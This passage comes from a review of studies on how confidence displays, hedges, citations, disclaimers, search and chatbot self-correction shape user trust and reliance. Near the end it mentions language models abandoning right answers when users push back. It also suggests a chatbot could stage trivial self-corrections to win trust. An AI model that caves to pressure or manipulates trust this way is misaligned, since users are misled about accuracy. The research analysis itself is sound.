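Even when the indicator showed low confidence, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. An answer that really had a 30% chance of being right should have scored lower, but the effect of high versus low confidence didn't differ significantly between percentages and the other displays. People seem to have understood whether the indicators meant high or low confidence, but they gave them very little weight.

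Percentages got the lowest trust ratings, slightly below text labels and source icons. That is a poor reason to prefer labels, because half of the answers were wrong, and an indicator that raised trust in all of them would have made things worse by leading people to trust the wrong ones more.

Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer was right. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference, but correctness had a very large effect. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right.

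Warren and colleagues argue that confident mistakes are especially damaging, because high confidence in a wrong answer reduced trust more than low confidence in a right one. That comparison doesn't show that confidence made the difference, since a wrong answer would reduce trust more than a right one even without a confidence indicator. Better evidence is that the effect of high or low confidence on the change in trust depended, though only very slightly, on whether the answer was right (*p* = 0.025). This result points in the same direction as the Marvin game, where five confident mistakes did lasting harm.

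Wording had a far larger effect in the Marvin game than in Warren and colleagues' study, probably because Marvin's players had little else to go on, could compare many phrases and had to choose whether to rely on each answer. Participants in the other study saw one complete answer and had nothing to decide. A typical chatbot user also sees a complete answer, but can compare it with other answers and may have to act on it, so the effect in everyday use could be between those found in the two studies.

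### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A single confidence score for a whole answer can hide which part is wrong. An answer about food poisoning may describe the symptoms correctly but get the incubation period wrong, and a reader who sees only "70% confident" won't know which part to check.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared ways of displaying uncertainty at different levels of detail. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people, nearly all with university degrees, eight difficult medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, half of the answers were wrong, and people could follow links or search the web. One group saw no indicator, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer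 with doubtful words shaded red.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indicator | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | – | – | 64.8% |
| One score | 65.7% | – | – | 61.7% |

People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI significantly more often but were no more accurate. If half of an AI's answers are wrong, an equal rise in agreement with right and wrong answers leaves accuracy unchanged. The researchers found no significant evidence that any display changed the gap between how often people agreed with right answers and how often they agreed with wrong ones.

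Shading may have reassured people because it also showed them which words were not red. Most words in an answer are easy to predict from the words before them, so few are marked red and the answer can look mostly reliable. The colour was based on word probabilities, which don't directly measure whether the claims are true.

People shown the diagram followed links and searched the web less than those with no indicator, although they agreed with the AI about as often. They were also less confident in their own answers (3.96 against 4.25 out of 5). The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a kind of internal check instead of looking for outside evidence. But the AI supplied both the answer and the scores, and the researchers deliberately left in the overconfidence that current models show, so more accurate scores might have led to better decisions.

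The displays also differed in form (a diagram, a bar and coloured words) and in the method behind their scores, as well as in level of detail. The results are therefore evidence about these particular displays and don't prove that word-by-word indicators always increase agreement.

Mei and colleagues tried to make detailed indicators more useful by adding reasons and suggestions. They first asked 12 regular users of language models to mark anything doubtful in AI-written texts. Exact dates, numbers and names often made the participants suspicious, although such details can also make a text seem authoritative. The participants wanted the system to show the most important problems first, rather than every possible problem at once, and to explain why the text was doubtful.

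U-Lens highlights passages in an answer and lists them in order of priority. Clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking the model to clarify. The tool can also flag two statements that seem to conflict, such as a discovery date that comes after the first recorded observation.

In the main experiment, 18 people prepared AI-written background texts for an imaginary teammate. They could check only five statements in each text. Everyone used U-Lens for one text and, for another, a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same program to estimate support, so the comparison mainly tests how U-Lens selected, explained and presented the doubtful parts.

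People using U-Lens wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 for people using the simpler display. They also finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29 and reported less mental effort. They correctly judged 72.5% of the statements they checked, compared with 62.5% with the simpler display, but this difference was not statistically significant, and a study of 18 people could easily have missed a real one.

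People who waste fewer checks may still leave as many errors in the finished text. Six participants worried that focusing on highlighted passages broke up their reading or made them overlook the rest. One said there was no way they would check a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. Readers may then treat an unmarked sentence like a plain statement, taking the lack of a warning as a sign that it is safe.

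### When hedging does more harm than good

If a chatbot hedged every answer, no error would go unmarked, but the hedges wouldn't help readers tell which answers to doubt. Readers who take "I'm not sure" as seriously as the players in the Marvin game did will reject or recheck many good answers, while those who get used to the phrase may ignore it even when there is good reason to doubt the answer.

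Kim and colleagues' results show how the cost depends on the AI's accuracy. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered the share of people who answered correctly from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised that share from 43.6% to 52.0%. If the AI is right with probability *p* and hedges at random, each hedge changes people's accuracy by

−3.0*p* + 8.4(1 − *p*)

percentage points. This is positive only when *p* is below about 0.74. For impersonal hedges, which cost 11.7 points when the AI was right and gained 15.2 when it was wrong, the limit is about 0.57. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower people's accuracy by about two points in the first person and nine in the impersonal form. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, and people might react differently to hedges from a more accurate system. But they show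 why a result from an AI that was right half the time can't justify hedging everywhere.

Hedges can help readers much more when they track accuracy, as Steyvers and colleagues found when the wording matched the model's confidence. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and hedges 50 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. A reader who checks only the 95 hedged answers can catch 50 errors. If the chatbot had hedged 95 answers at random, the reader would catch nine or ten. The other 50 errors are still among the unhedged answers, which readers now have more reason to believe because 94% of them are right.

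For readers to catch more of those errors, the chatbot has to hedge more answers, including right ones. If it hedged 80 wrong answers and 270 right ones, the reader would need 255 extra checks to catch 30 more errors. At two minutes per check, each extra error caught would take 17 minutes. That is worthwhile if it prevents a missed registration deadline, but not if it only corrects the colour of a football shirt, so the same threshold for hedging can't suit both questions.

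## Warnings, sources, corrections and checking

Confidence indicators and well-placed hedges depend on a good estimate of which answers are likely to be wrong. Publishers of reference works do without such estimates. They admit in general terms that errors are possible, cite sources, publish corrections and leave readers free to check elsewhere. AI companies can add all of these features to a chatbot, but an encyclopedia's editors do much of the work behind them, and without editors more of that work falls to the reader.

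### A notice on every answer

In January 2026, ChatGPT showed users the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Greussing and colleagues tested a similar notice in October 2023, in the first of their two sunscreen studies. They asked 508 adults in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, then showed them a conversation with a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Some participants, chosen at random, first read a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible problems with quality.

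The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Each difference was roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. The study had about a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so a smaller effect is still possible. People's existing attitudes towards chatbots predicted both ratings far better than the disclaimer did.

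Some people may not have taken the disclaimer in, since 55% of participants failed a question about what they had learned of ChatAI's data sources, but the researchers still found no significant effect after excluding them. All the information about sunscreen was correct, so a disclaimer that made people doubt it would have made their judgements worse. This study therefore can't show whether a warning protects people from errors.

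Another reason to expect little from a notice on every answer is that it can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, just as an assured tone that never varies can't. It could still improve calibration. If 86% of a chatbot's answers are right, the notice might lead a reader who expected 95% to lower that estimate to 86%.

Wikipedia has a general disclaimer too, but its volunteers also tag particular sentences "citation needed". Greussing and colleagues similarly suggest testing warnings about specific pieces of information, which earlier research found more effective than generic ones. To add a specific warning, a person or program must first identify which sentence is doubtful.

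### Citations that people don't open

A citation gives readers evidence if the cited page supports the claim and they read it. It is also an authority cue, because it makes an answer look well researched even to readers who never click it. Researchers can separate these effects by attaching citations that don't support the claims. If trust still rises, the content of the cited pages can't be the reason.

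In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. Each of 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. Some people saw citations to web pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others saw citations to pages from other participants' questions.

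Ding and colleagues found that average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their analysis, including citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. That is around a twentieth of a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance.

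The penalty for random citations is puzzling. People could discover that a source was irrelevant only by holding the mouse over the citation's number to see its address, and they did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Some of the penalty may therefore be a chance difference between the groups. If so, an unread random citation could raise trust by more than 0.13 points.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide stronger evidence. In a preregistered experiment, they showed search results to 4,927 people, a representative sample of US adults, on questions such as how often adults need vaccines. People trusted the same text less when they believed AI had written it. Reference links significantly raised their trust in the AI's answers and their willingness to share them. The links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were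 valid. (Warren and colleagues, by contrast, found that source icons did no more for an answer's perceived accuracy than other indicators.)

### When the links are good

Li and Aral measured trust, which can differ from reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how links affect the answers people give. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer included a paragraph of explanation and whether it included three links, all to real, relevant pages.

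| Theta's response | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links made people more accurate in both cases, and the gain was largest when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation. Even then, people followed more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

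Participants rarely used the links as evidence, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When a wrong answer came with links, they clicked at least one on 154 of 616 occasions, and then answered correctly 57 times (37%). They were right 24% of the time when they didn't click, and 20% when the wrong answer had no links. People who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so reading the pages may not explain the whole difference.

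Adding links also made people more confident when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation. Their average confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of those answers were still wrong.

Leaving out the explanation helped people avoid wrong answers, but it also made them reject more right ones. If an AI is right with probability *p*, showing links alone instead of links with an explanation changes people's accuracy by

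−6.5*p* + 8.7(1 − *p*)

percentage points, which is positive only when *p* is below about 0.57. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would do about five points worse without the explanation, assuming that they treated its answers as they treated Theta's.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People were right 30% of the time with the self-contradictory explanations, compared with 17% for wrong explanations that were consistent. However, only three questions had contradictions, and they may have been easier.

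Still, about 70% of people accepted an answer that the explanation contradicted. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, most people noticed contradictions, but the researchers had asked them to look for errors. People may be able to spot a contradiction but still miss it when they aren't asked to look.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

The links in that experiment were better than many that chatbots provide. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. They then retrieved the cited pages, recorded whether each link worked, and used an AI judge to assess whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. They calibrated the judge's assessments of support by reviewing 50 to 100 of them. These are the results for four of the models.

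| Model | Link worked | Page on the right topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicked a link and glanced at the headline would usually find nothing wrong. They would have to read the page to discover that it didn't support the claim, and that takes much longer.

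The figures for support may be too low. The judge marked a claim as unsupported if the page didn't mention it or the evidence was uncertain, and the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A claim that the cited page doesn't support can still be true. Newer models have replaced the ones in the table, and a long research report is harder to cite accurately than a short answer. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as web searches, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%.

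Other tests give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The paper itself studies a different fault, citations to pages that don't exist. Readers can catch many of these by clicking the link, which is easier than checking whether a real page supports the claim.

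A citation is also not a reliable sign that an answer is accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but ranked third in accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth at 85.0%. About 15% of GPT-5's answers were wrong but only about 2% had no citation, so at least 85% of its wrong answers had one. Across the six chatbots, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was not significant, though with so few chatbots only an almost perfect correlation would be.

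### A search engine beside the chatbot

Readers can check a chatbot's answer without relying on its links. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened Google's results for the question. People could also use other websites and chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited. For each person, the chatbot's first answer was right on three questions and wrong on three. Some people, chosen at random, got a warm version that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

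People still did badly when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers analysed these answers with a logistic regression, whose intercept was −1.75. For someone with average trust, confidence and so on, using the neutral chatbot on a typical question, this gives a chance of answering correctly of

1 / (1 + *e*^1.75) ≈ 0.15.

Guessing among the four options would give a 0.25 probability of a correct answer. When the chatbot was right, the intercept was 1.11, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.75. These estimates are for a typical person and question, so the raw averages may differ.

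Searching may have helped so little because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. One asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela, the chatbot's wrong answer, above it. A search is much less likely to reveal an error like this than a wrong registration deadline, which people can check on an official website. The number of ordinary websites people visited was not significantly related to their accuracy.

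People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall. But they did no better on the questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason for their accuracy.

Most participants were consistent in whether they checked answers. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to look elsewhere. Almost nobody used the chatbot's own citations, which accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited.

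Every participant could search the web, so the experiment shows that overreliance remained even with search, but not how much search reduced it. Most people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

The warm manner had no significant effect on how often people checked or how accurate they were, but it did make them agree more often with the chatbot's wrong answers (*p* = 0.030). The researchers' estimates imply that, for a typical person and question, this agreement rose from about 35% to 53%. Agreement can rise without an equal fall in accuracy because each question had three wrong options, so a person could switch from one wrong answer to another without becoming less accurate.

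Yazan and colleagues call this an indirect effect on reliance, and suggest that warmth leads people to favour the chatbot when other sources conflict with it. However, warmth increased agreement with right answers by almost as much (0.66 on the regression's scale, compared with 0.72), though that result just missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to make people more inclined to agree in general, with little sign that it makes them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

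### A chatbot that corrects itself

A chatbot's correction, unlike an encyclopedia's, normally reaches only one reader. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether the source of a correction matters. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite dishes. Drew then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, people received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page. The table gives the average results on seven-point scales.

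| Source of the correction | Fall in belief in the false claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections didn't differ significantly in how much they reduced the false belief. But people rated Drew about 0.8 points more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself.

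Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserves a chatbot's credibility. But they measured credibility only at the end, and every participant received a correction, so the results can't show whether the chatbot gained credibility by admitting the error or lost it when someone else pointed the error out. The statistical tests also appear to cover only 102 of the 120 participants.

Some extra credibility would be reasonable if a chatbot could find its own errors. Suppose that a share *e* of its answers is wrong, and that it later corrects a share *r* of those without changing any right ones. Among the answers it leaves alone, the share that is wrong is

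*e*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *er*).

If 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and it corrects half of the wrong ones, about 5% of the answers it leaves uncorrected are wrong. A user who has seen it correct itself would have good reason to trust the uncorrected answers more.

Drew had no such ability, because the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. People still drew conclusions about its other claims. One participant said "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". So self-correction in this experiment was largely a new authority cue. A company could exploit it by having a chatbot admit a few trivial mistakes.

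Drew may have deserved part of the higher rating, though. When Drew made the correction, it also presented the evidence against its earlier claim, so people in that group saw it give one more good answer than the other groups did.

Outside the laboratory, a chatbot can also change an answer that was right. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models often changed their answers when users challenged them. An apology and a new answer are therefore weak evidence that the old answer was wrong, and a user who admires the apology may be less likely to check.

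The friendly small talk may have mattered too. Among the people Drew itself corrected, those who had told it more about themselves changed their minds more (*r* = 0.38). The other two groups showed almost no such correlation. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so this needs a larger test. If a bond with a chatbot makes its corrections more persuasive, it may also make the chatbot's errors more persuasive. One participant in the web page group thought Drew had probably seemed credible because it was so pleasant.

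### What each design asks of the reader

The four designs differ in how much work the reader must do and in whether and how they distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

| Design | What the reader has to do | What can reveal a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | Remember it, choose which answers to check, then check them | Nothing in the notice itself |
| Citations | Open the page and find the claim | The cited page, if it is accurate |
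| Web search | Search, then decide between sources that disagree | The search results, if good sources agree |
| Self-correction | Still be in the conversation | The chatbot, if it can detect its own errors |

Notices, citations and search engines leave readers to decide which answers to check, and readers don't seem to check wrong answers more often than right ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw links without an explanation clicked one for 28% of the right answers and 28% of the wrong ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, whether the chatbot was right also made no significant difference to whether people visited other websites. A compulsory check, like one version of Liao and Sundar's verification button, would cover every wrong answer, but readers would spend most of their effort on right ones. Self-correction spares readers the choice, but like a confidence indicator,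 it requires the system to detect which of its answers are doubtful.

A hedge could help readers decide when to open a link. Sohn, Hong and Park tested hedges and source links together in a pilot study with six participants, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Participants checked the source for 70% of answers hedged with "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers without a hedge. After checking, they accepted 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated. Both results need a much larger test because the sample was so small. Half of the chatbot's answers were correct, and an answer can be correct even when its source is unrelated, so participants who rejected answers for their bad citations probably rejected some correct ones.
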